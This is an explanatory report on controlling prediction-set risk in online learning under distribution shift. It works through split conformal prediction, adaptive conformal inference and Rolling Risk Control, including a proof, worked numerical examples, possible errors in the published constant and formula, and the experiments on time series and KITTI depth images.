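# Controlling risk in online learning under distribution shift, for one risk and for several

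## What does it mean to control a risk on a stream of data?

In online learning, a machine learning model works through a stream of cases. It makes a prediction, receives the correct answer some time later, updates, and goes on to the next case. Forecasts of electricity prices, wind power and road traffic often work this way. The probability distribution behind such data usually changes over time, which statisticians call distribution shift. Traffic changes with the season and prices jump, so a model that did well in March can be poor by July.

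A single predicted number doesn't show how far off it might be, so many methods output a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers. For a quantity such as a distance, the set is usually an interval. A wide interval indicates a lot of uncertainty, but it is useful only if the user knows how often the intervals fail. Risk control means fixing that failure rate in advance. For data that do not shift, the main tool is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed from the late 1990s on. For data that may shift in any way, *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) proposed Rolling Risk Control (Rolling RC). This method holds the long-run failure rate at a level the user picks and gives the user considerable freedom to define failure.

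### The protocol, round by round

A camera on a car serves as the running example. The task is to estimate, for every pixel of the image, how far away the object in that pixel is. A sensor can measure these distances, but a high-resolution measurement takes longer to acquire than a colour image, so an estimate from the image is useful in the meantime. In round t, five things happen:

1. A colour image Xₜ arrives.
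2. The method issues a prediction set Cₜ(Xₜ), which here consists of one interval of distances for each pixel. Three ingredients go into it: the image, the base learner (the predictive model, here a neural network) in its current state, and a number θₜ, the calibration parameter. A larger θ gives larger sets.
3. The sensor delivers the true distances Yₜ.
4. A loss function compares the set with the truth and returns a number lₜ.
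5. The method adjusts θ in the light of lₜ and retrains the base learner on the new pair, and the next image arrives.

The user chooses the loss. For the camera, Feldman and colleagues use the share of pixels whose true distance lies outside the interval, so if 15,000 of an image's 100,000 pixels fall outside, the loss is 0.15. The simplest loss is the miss indicator, which equals 1 when the true answer lies outside the set and 0 when it lies inside. Its average is the miscoverage rate, and coverage is one minus that rate.

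The risk is the value that the average loss over t rounds, (l₁ + … + lₜ)/t, approaches as t grows. Controlling the risk means making that value equal to a target level r. With r = 20%, three images with losses of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15 are on target as a group, although none of them is on its own. Requiring equality is more useful than requiring "at most r", because intervals that run from zero to infinity can bring the loss to zero.

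In the camera experiment, the researchers fitted a first model on 6,000 images, then switched to online training with calibration, and measured the results on images 8,001 to 10,000. The intervals contained the true distance for 80.00% of pixels, averaged over the images, as intended. However, their average length was 18.04 metres, which is wide for driving, so the failure rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the intervals are to a driver.

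The risk in the protocol is an average over the rounds that actually took place, whereas most of statistics uses "risk" for the expected loss, an average over all the data that a probability distribution might have produced. The two notions support quite different guarantees, and this report covers the older one, expected loss, first.

### Calibrating once, on data that do not shift

Split conformal prediction is the simplest method of the older kind. In a reduced version of the camera task, a model predicts only the distance to the vehicle ahead. An engineer trains the model on one batch of images, then runs it on 99 images not used in training and records the absolute error on each. In conformal methods, such a number is called a score, and a higher score means worse agreement between the model and the truth. In this example, the sorted errors rise from 0.03 to 2.97 metres in steps of 0.03.

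The target is 90% coverage. The rule in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) is to multiply 0.90 by the number of held-out scores plus one, round up, and take the score at that position in the list sorted from smallest to largest. Here 0.90 × 100 = 90, and the 90th smallest error is 2.70 metres, so every later prediction gets a margin of 2.70 metres on either side. If the model predicts a distance of 31 metres for the next vehicle, the interval runs from 28.3 to 33.7 metres.

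A counting argument explains why the rule uses the 90th smallest error. The unknown error on the new image and the 99 old errors make 100 in total. If the new image is no different in kind from the old ones, and no two errors tie, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the truth exactly when the new error is at most 2.70 metres, which means its rank is 90 or lower, and this has a 90 in 100 chance. The "plus one" in the rule accounts for the new image. It is also why very small samples fail. With eight held-out errors, the rule requires the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the only safe interval is the whole line.

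The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals, but the coverage is the same. The argument does require the data to be "no different in kind", or more exactly, exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) uses two coin tosses to show that exchangeability does not require independence. The tosses are exchangeable as long as heads-then-tails has the same probability as tails-then-heads, even if they influence each other.

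The 90% is a probability over the draw of all 100 images, including the 99 old ones. If those 99 happen to be unrepresentative, the true coverage will be somewhat above or below 90%. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, quote a bound on the average size of this gap for independent draws and scores without ties. With 99 past scores, the bound is about six percentage points, and it shrinks as scores accumulate.

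A miss indicator is a crude loss for some tasks. When a tagger lists the objects in a photograph, for example, the correct answer is a set of tags, such as person, umbrella, handbag and traffic light. Requiring the output to contain every true tag may force very long lists, and a user may prefer to limit the share of true tags left out (the false negative rate). *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) showed that the conformal argument extends to any bounded loss that never rises when the set grows. The tagger scores each possible tag between 0 and 1 and outputs those that score at least 1 − θ. With 99 held-out photographs, a loss between 0 and 1 and a target of 10%, the method picks the smallest θ at which the 99 losses plus 1, divided by 100, total at most 0.10. The added 1 is the largest loss the new photograph could have. The held-out losses can therefore total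 at most 9. If the loss is the miss indicator, this allows at most nine misses out of 99, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. In an experiment on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object categories, the method was calibrated on 4,000 images in each of 1,000 random splits. The false negative rate averaged 0.0996 against a target of 0.1.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

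Suppose the 99 calibration images were all taken in daytime, and the model's errors all double at night. The errors now rise in steps of six centimetres up to 5.94 metres, but the margin is still 2.70 metres. Only the 45 smallest of the 99 errors fit inside it, so coverage drops from 90% to about 45%. More calibration data would not help, since 10,000 daytime images would give nearly the same margin. A shift in the other direction causes a less obvious problem. If the errors halve, the margin covers all of them, but the intervals are about twice as wide as they need to be.

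*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on managing the cost and carbon footprint of AI agents, reports a case where a conformal threshold was too conservative after a shift. The threshold was calibrated on data from short conversations and applied to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% against a target of 90%, which in that application meant rejecting work unnecessarily. Updating the threshold online brought coverage back to 90.0%. The experiment used one corpus, one split and a deliberately constructed shift, so we can infer little about other streams from the size of the error.

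Adding each new error to the calibration list as it arrives works when the data settle down again, but it fails on some streams. For example, if a camera lens slowly fogs over, each error may be larger than all the earlier ones. Because the threshold is always one of the past errors, the method then misses in every round for as long as the fog thickens.

### Assuming a shift of a limited kind

One response is to keep the probability guarantee and make an assumption about the shift, such as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays fixed. If night images make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the traffic in use, the method should give each night image a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 5/9 when it picks its threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that this weighting restores the coverage guarantee, and *Conformal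 Risk Control* extends it to other monotone losses. The user must know the ratio between the new and old frequencies, or estimate it from unlabelled data and accept the error in the estimate. The calibration set must also contain some night images.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) does not require the ratio to be known. The method gives each calibration point a weight fixed in advance, typically higher for recent points, and its bound on the expected loss holds under any shift. However, the bound adds to the target a weighted sum of distances, one per calibration point. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if that point and the new one trade places. The distance used is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. If the data are exchangeable,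 every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee.

Suppose the data drift slowly, so that the distance grows by 0.001 for each step into the past, and the weights shrink by 1% per step, as in one of the paper's experiments. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a long calibration history, the extra term is then nearly 0.10, so a target of 10% gives a bound of nearly 20%. In the first minutes after a sudden nightfall, all the calibration images are from daytime, so the distances are close to their maximum of 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. In practice nobody knows the distances, so the user has to assume that they are small.

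Other methods rely on different assumptions. For example, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) considers a classifier applied to new, unlabeled data and assumes that the shift in inputs within each class is bounded. Its method reduces the loss of coverage but produces larger prediction sets.

### A guarantee about the sequence itself

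The alternative is to give up the probability statement and use a sequence guarantee, under which the average loss over the rounds approaches r on every sequence of images and true distances. The sequence may come from a distribution that changes every minute, from no distribution at all, or from an opponent who picks each image to do the most harm (an adversarial sequence). For Rolling RC, Feldman and colleagues prove that the gap between the average loss and r after T rounds is at most a known constant divided by T. If the constant were 5, the average after 1,000 rounds would be within half a percentage point of the target, whether the lens was fogging or the day was clear.

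Such a guarantee is possible because the method can adjust its predictions in response to past losses. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021 for the miss indicator. ACI enlarges its prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit. Rolling RC applies the same feedback to other losses.

If the data are exchangeable, split conformal prediction gives the interval for a particular image, say the 5,000th, at least a 90% chance of containing the true value. A sequence guarantee gives no such probability for a single image, because it constrains only the running total of misses, which can occur anywhere in the stream as long as the total stays within the limit.

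Neither guarantee implies the other. Split conformal prediction can miss its long-run target on some sequences, as the fogging lens example shows. Gui and colleagues point out that ACI with a fixed step size keeps moving its threshold after every observation, so the chance of coverage in the next round keeps fluctuating around the target even when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

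The two also differ in whether they need true answers after deployment. Split conformal prediction needs none once its threshold is calibrated. The feedback methods need one in every round, because they respond to the loss, which can't be computed without the sensor reading in step 3. If a car's depth sensor fails at dusk, the car can still make predictions with its camera and base learner, but the sequence guarantee only covers the rounds up to the last measurement.

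## How does the update rule hold the average loss at its target?

Rolling RC takes its update rule from ACI. Split conformal prediction takes its margin from a fixed position in the sorted list of past scores, but ACI moves that position after every round.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, write α for the miscoverage rate the user wants and αₜ for the rate the method requests in round t. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the recent scores. When the true answer arrives, errₜ records a miss as 1 and a hit as 0, and the next request is

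αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where the step size γ is a fixed positive number.

In their experiments, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Their stock-market experiment uses a list of 1,250 scores, one per trading day. At αₜ = 0.1, the threshold is the 1,125th smallest score. A miss lowers αₜ to 0.0955, and the next threshold is the 1,131st smallest. After 23 misses in a row from 0.1, αₜ is below 0. No past score is then large enough to be the threshold, so the method outputs the whole line, which cannot miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the method outputs the empty set, which always misses.

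Those two extremes are enough for a guarantee on every data sequence. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so after 18,100 rounds the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of the target.

### From misses to other losses

ACI's set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold. This comparison gives only a yes or a no, which is the miss indicator. Similarly, a position in the list of past scores corresponds only to a miscoverage rate, because a threshold with 10% of those scores above it would have missed in 10% of those rounds.

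In the camera example, ACI needs one score per image, and an obvious candidate is the largest error of any pixel. ACI would then control how often at least one pixel falls outside its interval, so one stray pixel in 100,000 would count as a miss of the whole image. If a user wants the share of pixels outside their intervals to average 20%, no position in the list of scores corresponds to that target. This is why Feldman and colleagues write that one cannot simply plug another loss into ACI.

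The difficulty comes from the scores, though. The feedback itself works just as well if errₜ is a number such as 0.15. Rolling RC therefore keeps the feedback and drops the requirement that a score determine the loss. The set-building function f turns θ into a prediction set in whatever way the user likes, the loss function grades the finished set, and θ moves according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(lₜ − r).

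A loss above the target raises θ, which enlarges the sets, and a loss below the target lowers θ, which shrinks them. The size of each move is proportional to the loss's distance from the target. For the three camera images with losses of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15, a target of 20% and γ = 0.5, θ falls by 0.05, rises by 0.075 and then falls by 0.025. It ends where it began because the three losses average exactly 20%. The proof below uses this link between the net change in θ and the average loss.

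ACI is the special case of Rolling RC in which the loss is the miss indicator, r equals α, and θ equals 1 − αₜ. The signs flip because ACI lowers its parameter after a miss, while Rolling RC raises it.

The method retrains the base learner only at the end of each round, so the loss always measures a prediction on data the base learner had not yet seen.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster predicts a single number each round, and the prediction set is the closed interval from the forecast minus θ to the forecast plus θ. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, r is 0.1, γ is 0.5 and θ starts at 2. A hit changes θ by 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05, and a miss changes it by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.45. The forecast is off by 1 for the first 20 rounds and by 4 from round 21 on.

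| Rounds | Forecast error | θ going into each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 | 2.00, 1.95, … down to 1.05 | 20 hits |
| 21–27 | 4 | 1.00, 1.45, 1.90, 2.35, 2.80, 3.25, 3.70 | 7 misses |
| 28–31 | 4 | 4.15, 4.10, 4.05, 4.00 | 4 hits |
| 32 | 4 | 3.95 | miss |
| 33–41 | 4 | 4.40, 4.35, … down to 4.00 | 9 hits |
| 42 | 4 | 3.95 | miss, after which rounds 33–42 repeat |

In the first 20 rounds the intervals are wider than they need to be, and the rule narrows them almost to the size of the errors, so they have little margin when the distribution shifts. Seven misses follow in a row before θ passes 4, and after round 27 the miscoverage rate is 7/27, or 26%.

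From round 33 on, one round in ten is a miss. Nine downward steps of 0.05 cancel one upward step of 0.45, so θ can stay near the same level only if misses occur at that rate. A different γ would change how far θ swings and how many misses follow the shift, but the steps would still cancel at one miss in ten, because γ multiplies both kinds of step.

The effect of the early misses on the average fades slowly. There are 14 misses in the first 100 rounds, 104 in the first 1,000 and 1,004 in the first 10,000. The count is exactly four above target each time, so the miscoverage rate falls from 14% to 10.4% to 10.04%. Those four extra misses moved θ from 2 to 4. Raising θ by one unit requires 1/γ = 2 units of loss above the target, however quickly they accumulate.

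### The theorem and its conditions

Feldman and colleagues prove their guarantee, a gap of at most a constant divided by T, under these conditions:

1. There are two numbers m and M, the safeguard bounds, such that f outputs every possible answer whenever θ > M and the empty set whenever θ < m. This has to hold for every input and every state of the base learner.
2. The loss always lies between −B and B, for some positive number B.
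3. Whatever the true answer is, the full set of answers has a loss below r and the empty set has a loss above r.
4. γ, m and M stay fixed for the whole run.

For the miss indicator, the full set has loss 0 and the empty set has loss 1, so the third condition allows every target strictly between 0 and 1. It rules out a target of 0 because even the full set's loss isn't below 0.

The list has no condition on the data or on the accuracy of the base learner. It also doesn't require the loss to fall as the set grows, which Conformal Risk Control does require. Feldman and colleagues explain their rule by assuming that larger sets have lower losses, which a user would normally want, but their proof uses only what happens above M and below m.

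The worked example meets only half of the first condition. When θ is negative, the lower end of the interval lies above the upper end, so the interval is empty and m is 0. The user has to supply an upper bound, for instance by telling the method to output the whole line whenever θ exceeds 10.

### The proof

The first step is to show that θ stays bounded. Since lₜ and r both lie between −B and B, one update moves θ by at most 2γB. If θ is at or below M before an update, it is at most M + 2γB afterwards. If θ is above M, the set contains every answer, the loss is below r, and the update lowers θ. So θ never exceeds M′ = M + 2γB, provided it starts below that value. The same argument in the other direction shows that θ never falls below m′ = m − 2γB.

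The second step adds up the updates. Each one says that the new θ minus the old θ equals γ(lₜ − r). When we add the first T of them, every intermediate value of θ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and so cancels. (Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes.) What remains on the left is the final value, θ_end, minus the starting value θ₁. On the right is γ times the total loss minus T times r. Dividing by γT gives

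average loss − r = (θ_end − θ₁)/(γT).

This equation is exact. In the worked example, θ is 4 after 1,000 rounds, and (4 − 2)/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.004, the gap between 10.4% and 10%.

The first step puts θ_end between m′ and M′. The gap between the average loss and r is therefore at most

max(θ₁ − m′, M′ − θ₁)/(γT),

which shrinks to zero as T grows. That completes the proof.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that Gibbs and Candès had already used the same two steps for ACI. ACI's parameter has safeguards at 0 and 1. If the loss and the target both lie between 0 and 1, one update moves θ by at most γ. The overshoot is then γ instead of 2γB, and the formula becomes the ACI bound given above.

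The second step requires a fixed γ. If γ changed from round to round, the sum would weight the losses unequally and no longer give their plain average.

### What the safeguards do

The equation in the second step holds even when the method fails completely, so it guarantees nothing unless something keeps θ_end within limits. For example, suppose the fogging camera lens makes the forecast error start at 2.5 and grow by 0.5 each round, while θ starts at 2 and the other settings stay as before. θ can rise by at most 0.45 per round, so it always stays below the error. Without an upper safeguard, the method misses in every round and its miscoverage rate stays at 100%.

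With M = 10, θ reaches 10.10 after 18 misses, and the method outputs the whole line. That round and the next are hits, which bring θ back down to 10.00. The interval is then finite again, and it misses. From then on the method repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one finite interval that misses. The long-run miscoverage rate is 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but none of the intervals in the cycle is useful.

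The lower safeguard matters when the base learner is too good. Suppose every forecast is exactly right. Any interval with θ of 0 or more then contains the truth, so θ falls until it reaches −0.05, where the interval is empty. An empty interval counts as a miss, so θ jumps back to 0.40 and starts to fall again. A perfect forecaster thus has a miscoverage rate of 10%, because the method outputs an empty set in one round out of ten. If the user didn't allow empty sets, the rate would be 0%, which is better for most purposes but isn't equal to r.

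Feldman and colleagues describe the bounds as protection against extreme, adversarial changes in the data, and they don't expect a reasonable model to reach them. In their regression experiments they set the bounds to −9,999 and 9,999, far outside the range the data could require.

### A missing factor in the published constant

The maximum in the bound depends on the starting value. Feldman and colleagues also give a simpler constant that covers every starting value between m′ and M′, namely the full width of that range divided by γ. In the appendix to their paper, the gap is at most C/T with

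C = (M − m + 4γB)/γ.

In the theorem itself, the constant is M − m + 4γB, without the division by γ. It is still written this way in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2023.

The appendix has the correct formula, as a check of the units shows. If θ is a half-width in metres, so is M − m, and switching to centimetres would make the theorem's constant 100 times larger, even though the losses and sets would be the same. Dividing by γ, which is also in metres, removes this dependence on the unit.

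The worked example with M = 10 leads to the same conclusion when γ is 0.05 instead of 0.5. θ falls from 2 to 1.9 during the first 20 rounds. After the shift each miss adds only 0.045, so θ needs 47 misses in a row to get past 4. After those 67 rounds, the miscoverage rate is 70%, which is 60 percentage points above the target. Without the division by γ, the constant is 10.2 and the allowed gap is 10.2/67, or about 15 points, which the actual gap exceeds. With the division, the constant is 204 and the allowed gap is 204/67, or about 3 (300 points). That bound holds, but only trivially, because a miscoverage rate can never exceed its target by that much.

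The difference hardly matters when the step size is near 1, but step sizes are often much smaller. A reader who relies on the theorem's version will then expect the average to settle far sooner than is guaranteed. With γ = 0.05, the error is a factor of 20.

### How soon does the bound mean anything?

Feldman and colleagues mention 0.05 as an example of a step size. With that step size, safeguards at ±9,999, losses between 0 and 1 and a start at θ = 0, the sharper form of the bound is 9,999.1/(0.05 × T), or about 200,000/T. After 12,000 rounds, the bound on the gap is almost 17, which does not restrict an average that lies between 0 and 1. Their regression runs were even shorter, with 8,000 rounds of calibration. The bound guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only after about 20 million rounds, or more than 2,000 years at one round per hour.

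The bound is still loose under other settings in the paper. The largest step size the researchers tried was 10, which reduces the bound to about 1,000/T, or 12.5 percentage points after 8,000 rounds. They also suggest a more modest safeguard for regression, set at 100 times the range of the outcomes in the training data. If the outcomes span ten standard deviations and the data have unit variance, M is 1,000. With γ = 0.05, the bound is then about 20,000/T, which is 2.5 after 8,000 rounds and so still rules nothing out.

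The bound is much tighter when θ is on a quantile scale from 0 to 1, as in ACI, where it represents a position in a sorted list. With γ = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.9, the bound is 20/T, which is 0.25 percentage points after 8,000 rounds and 0.17 after 12,000. The proof is the same in both cases, but on the quantile scale θ can move only about one unit before a safeguard takes over.

A low upper safeguard gives an earlier guarantee, but it also makes the method resort to uninformative sets sooner. If M is 10 in the half-width example, the bound is 18/T, but the method outputs the whole line as soon as θ passes 10, even though an interval of ±12 might have been enough. On the quantile scale, this happens whenever the required threshold exceeds the largest score in the method's list.

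Gibbs and Candès argue that a better proof could not give a faster rate without this trade, even for data that never shift, unless the starting value is good. They replace errₜ by its expected value and assume that the chance of a miss depends on αₜ through two straight lines, with a single request α* that gives exactly the desired miscoverage. The gap after many rounds is then close to |α₁ − α*|/(γT). Suppose the method starts at a request of 0.1, but the model is worse than its past scores suggest, so it takes a request of 0.02 to produce 10% misses. With γ = 0.005, the miscoverage rate over the first 1,000 rounds is about 1.6 percentage points too high. The bound for ACI allows 18 points because it must hold for every possible α*.

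### Why the experiments hit their target anyway

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on five real data sets (power consumption, household energy, road traffic, wind power and electricity prices) with a target of 90% coverage. They report coverage of exactly 90% with the ±9,999 safeguards in place. The guarantee can't explain this result, because it permits any level of coverage.

The equation from the proof shows that the gap between the average loss and its target depends on how far θ actually moved. The distance to the safeguards matters only in the worst case. In these experiments the outcomes had unit variance, so a margin of a few units covers nearly all of them. If θ ended the 4,000-round test period one unit above or below where it started, with γ = 0.05, the coverage would be off by 1/(0.05 × 4,000), or half a percentage point. In the depth experiment, coverage was 80.00% over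 2,000 test images, so the equation implies that θ finished within a tenth of γ of its value at the start of the test.

θ stays in a narrow range because the first step of the proof also works with the actual errors in place of the safeguards. In the worked example no error exceeds 4, so every interval with a half-width of 4 or more is a hit, and θ can't rise above 4.45. Nor can it fall below −0.05. On this particular stream, then, the gap is never more than 4.9/T, whether M is 10 or 9,999. The catch is that nobody knows the largest error in advance. A user who relies on this faster rate is assuming that the errors will stay moderate, which is a mild assumption for electricity prices in an ordinary year but is no longer a guarantee for every sequence.

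Gibbs and Candès also found that coverage stayed much closer to its target than the bound guarantees. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over windows of 500 trading days. The bound on αₜ guarantees only that the miscoverage rate in such a window is within 40 percentage points of its target. In the plots for four of the stocks, the rate varied no more than it would for independent draws with a 10% chance of a miss, and the researchers report good performance on all 12. They picked those four because the version with a fixed αₜ clearly failed on them. One was Fannie Mae, a mortgage company whose volatility the fixed version failed to cover in the 2008 financial crisis. In a second experiment, they predicted the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate the order of results on election night. The fixed version lost coverage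 when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%.

The stock data also include a case where αₜ had to move further. When the researchers scored forecasts by their raw error instead of their error relative to the forecast, typical scores differed greatly in size between calm and turbulent markets. Coverage over 500 days then varied much more widely around 90%, although the long-run guarantee was the same.

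Tuning also accounts for some of the agreement. For the regression tests, Feldman and colleagues considered only settings of the calibration method whose coverage on the preceding 4,000 rounds was within half a percentage point of the target. This would have excluded any step size too small to keep up with the data in those rounds. The results therefore show how the method performs after sensible tuning on recent data from the same stream. They are weaker evidence about a step size chosen without such tuning, from only the equation, the safeguards and a guess about how far θ will have to move.

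## Why does the base learner not matter for validity?

The loss depends only on the finished set and the true answer, so the base learner can affect it only through the set-building function f. The telescoping sum in the proof holds for any sequence of losses. The limits on θ depend only on what happens beyond the safeguard bounds, where f does not use the learner's output. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the base learner is a neural network, a straight-line fit or a random number generator.

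The user can also retrain the learner after every round, replace it halfway through or leave it unchanged. Feldman and colleagues recommend retraining because it helps the sets adapt to a shift, but they note that the guarantee holds without it, so a user can skip it to save computation.

The learner, together with f, determines how large the prediction sets must be, while the feedback rule controls the average loss. In the worked example, once the forecasts were off by 4, θ cycled between 3.95 and 4.40, and the intervals were 8.35 wide on average. If a better forecaster is always off by 1 on the same stream, θ cycles between 0.95 and 1.40, and the intervals are 2.35 wide on average. Both forecasters miss one time in ten. Long-run coverage of 90% is therefore not evidence that the underlying model is good.

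In a finite run, the learner also slightly affects the average loss, because it determines how far θ has to move. The worse forecaster had four more misses than the target as θ rose from 2 to 4, and the better forecaster had two fewer as θ fell from 2 to about 1. Coverage ends up slightly above target if a learner improves during the run and slightly below if it deteriorates.

### Evaluate first, then train

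Rolling RC uses each data point twice, first to update θ based on its loss and then to train the learner. In split conformal prediction this would be a mistake, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, so its errors on the training data are too small to calibrate with. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the 99 calibration images makes no errors on them, and the margin is zero.

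Rolling RC avoids the problem because it computes each loss before the learner trains on the new point. The user doesn't have to split the data into a training part and a calibration part, which Feldman, Ringel and colleagues call a key advantage in *Risk Control for Online Learning Models*, an earlier version of the paper.

The method would break if it trained on each point before computing the loss. Suppose the forecasts are always off by 4, but the learner memorises each point as soon as it trains on it. Every recorded error would then be zero, and θ would drop until it cycled between −0.05 and 0.40, with a recorded miscoverage of exactly 10%. However, the issued intervals would be at most 0.8 wide, so all of them would miss. The telescoping sum would still be correct, but for the losses computed after training, not the losses of the issued intervals.

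Overfitting can still make the sets larger. An overfitted learner makes bigger errors on new data, and θ has to rise to cover them.

### An interval built from two quantiles

An interval of the form "forecast plus or minus θ" has the same width for every input, so it is wider than necessary for inputs that are much easier to predict than others. When the outcome is a single number, Feldman and colleagues instead use quantile regression, where the learner estimates quantiles of the outcome given the input. For a coverage target of 90%, it estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the outcome should fall below 5% and 95% of the time.

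The learner trains on the pinball loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it is below. The average penalty is smallest when the outcome exceeds the estimate 5% of the time.

The prediction set in round t is then the interval

[q_low(Xₜ) − φ(θₜ), q_high(Xₜ) + φ(θₜ)],

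where q_low and q_high are the learner's two estimates and φ is a stretching function that converts θ into a correction. For example, if the estimated quantiles of an electricity price are 40 and 60 at night and 50 and 110 in the early evening, a correction of 5 gives intervals from 35 to 65 and from 45 to 115. The learner accounts for the difference between calm and volatile hours, and θ adds a correction common to both. If the learner's quantiles are exactly right, the correction should be zero, so Feldman and colleagues start θ at 0. A negative correction narrows a band that is too wide.

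Instead of adding a margin, f can use more extreme quantiles from the learner, such as 2% and 98%. For a classifier, f can add labels in order of estimated probability until the total reaches a threshold that depends on θ.

### Stretching functions

The simplest stretching function is the identity, φ(θ) = θ. Its drawback is that γ has to stay fixed, so the correction grows at the same slow pace whether the intervals are slightly too narrow or far too narrow.

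The exponential stretching function is

φ(θ) = e^θ − 1 for θ > 0, and φ(θ) = 1 − e^(−θ) for θ ≤ 0.

Near zero, exponential stretching behaves almost like the identity, but further out each step of θ has a larger effect. In the worked example with γ = 0.05 and a starting half-width of 2, the half-width passes 4 after 14 misses in a row, compared with 47 under the identity. In the long run, there are about 10 misses above target instead of 40, because θ moves by only about 0.5 instead of 2. However, the widths fluctuate more. Near a half-width of 4, a single miss widens the interval by about 0.23 on each side, compared with 0.045 under the identity.

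The error-adaptive function also takes into account how badly the last interval failed. It adds a second correction λ to θ:

φₜ(θ) = θ + λₜ, with λₜ = clip(λₜ₋₁ − a · sₜ₋₁ · exp(b · |lₜ₋₁ − r|)).

Here s is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the learner's band, positive if the outcome is outside the band and negative if it is inside. The constants a and b are positive tuning parameters, and "clip" keeps λ between a lower and an upper limit so that one outlier can't distort the intervals too much. With r = 0.1 and b = 1, the exponential factor is 2.46 after a miss and 1.11 after a hit, so misses count for more. In the appendix of the published paper, the first term is the exponential of θ instead of θ.

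The minus sign in this formula looks like a mistake. The stated purpose is to adapt quickly to large errors, but when an outcome falls outside the band, s is positive, so λ falls and the next interval is narrower. A plus sign would fit the stated purpose. The long-run guarantee holds with either sign because the safeguards on θ still force the full set or the empty set at the extremes. However, a user who implements the formula as printed may get poor intervals.

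### How to choose the step size

The guarantee holds for every positive γ, so γ can be tuned for other goals. Feldman and colleagues studied its effect on synthetic data whose distribution changed about every 500 rounds. A larger γ led to shorter runs of consecutive misses but wider intervals. With the largest γ, no two misses were consecutive, which they regard as a sign that the intervals are too conservative. If each round had an independent 10% chance of a miss, some misses would be consecutive, and the average run would last 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 rounds.

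For regression, Feldman and colleagues generally advise trying several values of γ on a stretch of validation data and keeping the one whose calibrated intervals have the lowest pinball loss. They did this in the preprint, with eight candidates from 0.025 to 0.35. For the published experiments, they widened the range to 0.005–10 and changed the rule. Among the settings with coverage close enough to 90%, they picked the one with the smallest product of average interval length and 1 + |average run of misses − 1.11|, which favours short intervals whose misses don't cluster.

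Both rules assume that later data will resemble the validation data, which is doubtful under distribution shift. The researchers call the approach a heuristic. They also list the fixed γ as a limitation, since a poor choice can delay the method's reaction to a shift. Their stretching functions partly address this, and they propose automatic tuning as future work.

### Five time series

In the experiments on the five time series, the base learner was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It received the three previous observations along with the current input, and after every round it took a few training steps on the most recent 512 observations. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random initialisations of the network.

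In the preprint, they fitted the network on the first 5,000 rounds, then started calibration, and measured the results on rounds 8,001 to 20,000. (The household energy series ends at round 19,735.) For the published version, they fitted on 12,000 rounds, tuned on the next 4,000, and measured on rounds 16,001 to 20,000. The network gets more data before calibration starts, but the test period is a third as long.

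Rolling RC reached the 90% coverage target on all five series, both with and without error-adaptive stretching. The published version of the paper also includes the same type of network without calibration, and its coverage missed the target. This comparison is the most direct evidence that coverage comes from the feedback rule rather than the base learner.

The researchers also compared Rolling RC with a variant of ACI whose learner trains on the same points that supply its scores. The variant reached 90% coverage too, but its intervals were wider than those of Rolling RC with error-adaptive stretching, and its misses came in longer runs. Stretching has several extra constants to tune, which could account for some of the advantage. In the preprint, however, Rolling RC did better than the variant even without stretching.

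Among the stretching functions, the error-adaptive one gave the narrowest intervals and the shortest runs of misses, but the identity and exponential functions reached the target coverage faster. This is surprising because the error-adaptive function was designed to speed up adaptation, and it suggests that the function mostly improves the shape of the intervals.

### Distances in a camera image

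The depth experiment from the first section applies the same rule to a much larger output, using images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The base learner was LeReS, a depth-estimation network that others had trained on about 300,000 images. Before the online phase, Feldman and colleagues made 60 training passes through the first 6,000 KITTI images.

One value of θ controls the intervals for the whole image, but f gives each pixel its own width. If the network estimates a distance d, the interval runs from d − λ · l to d + λ · u, where λ is the exponential stretch of θ, and l and u are the average amounts by which the network overestimated and underestimated the distance at that pixel over the last five images. If d is 20 metres, l is 0.5, u is 2 and λ is 3, the interval runs from 18.5 to 26 metres. Because the car moves, an object rarely stays at the same pixel, so the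 method first uses an optical-flow algorithm, which estimates how each part of the picture has moved, to align the earlier images.

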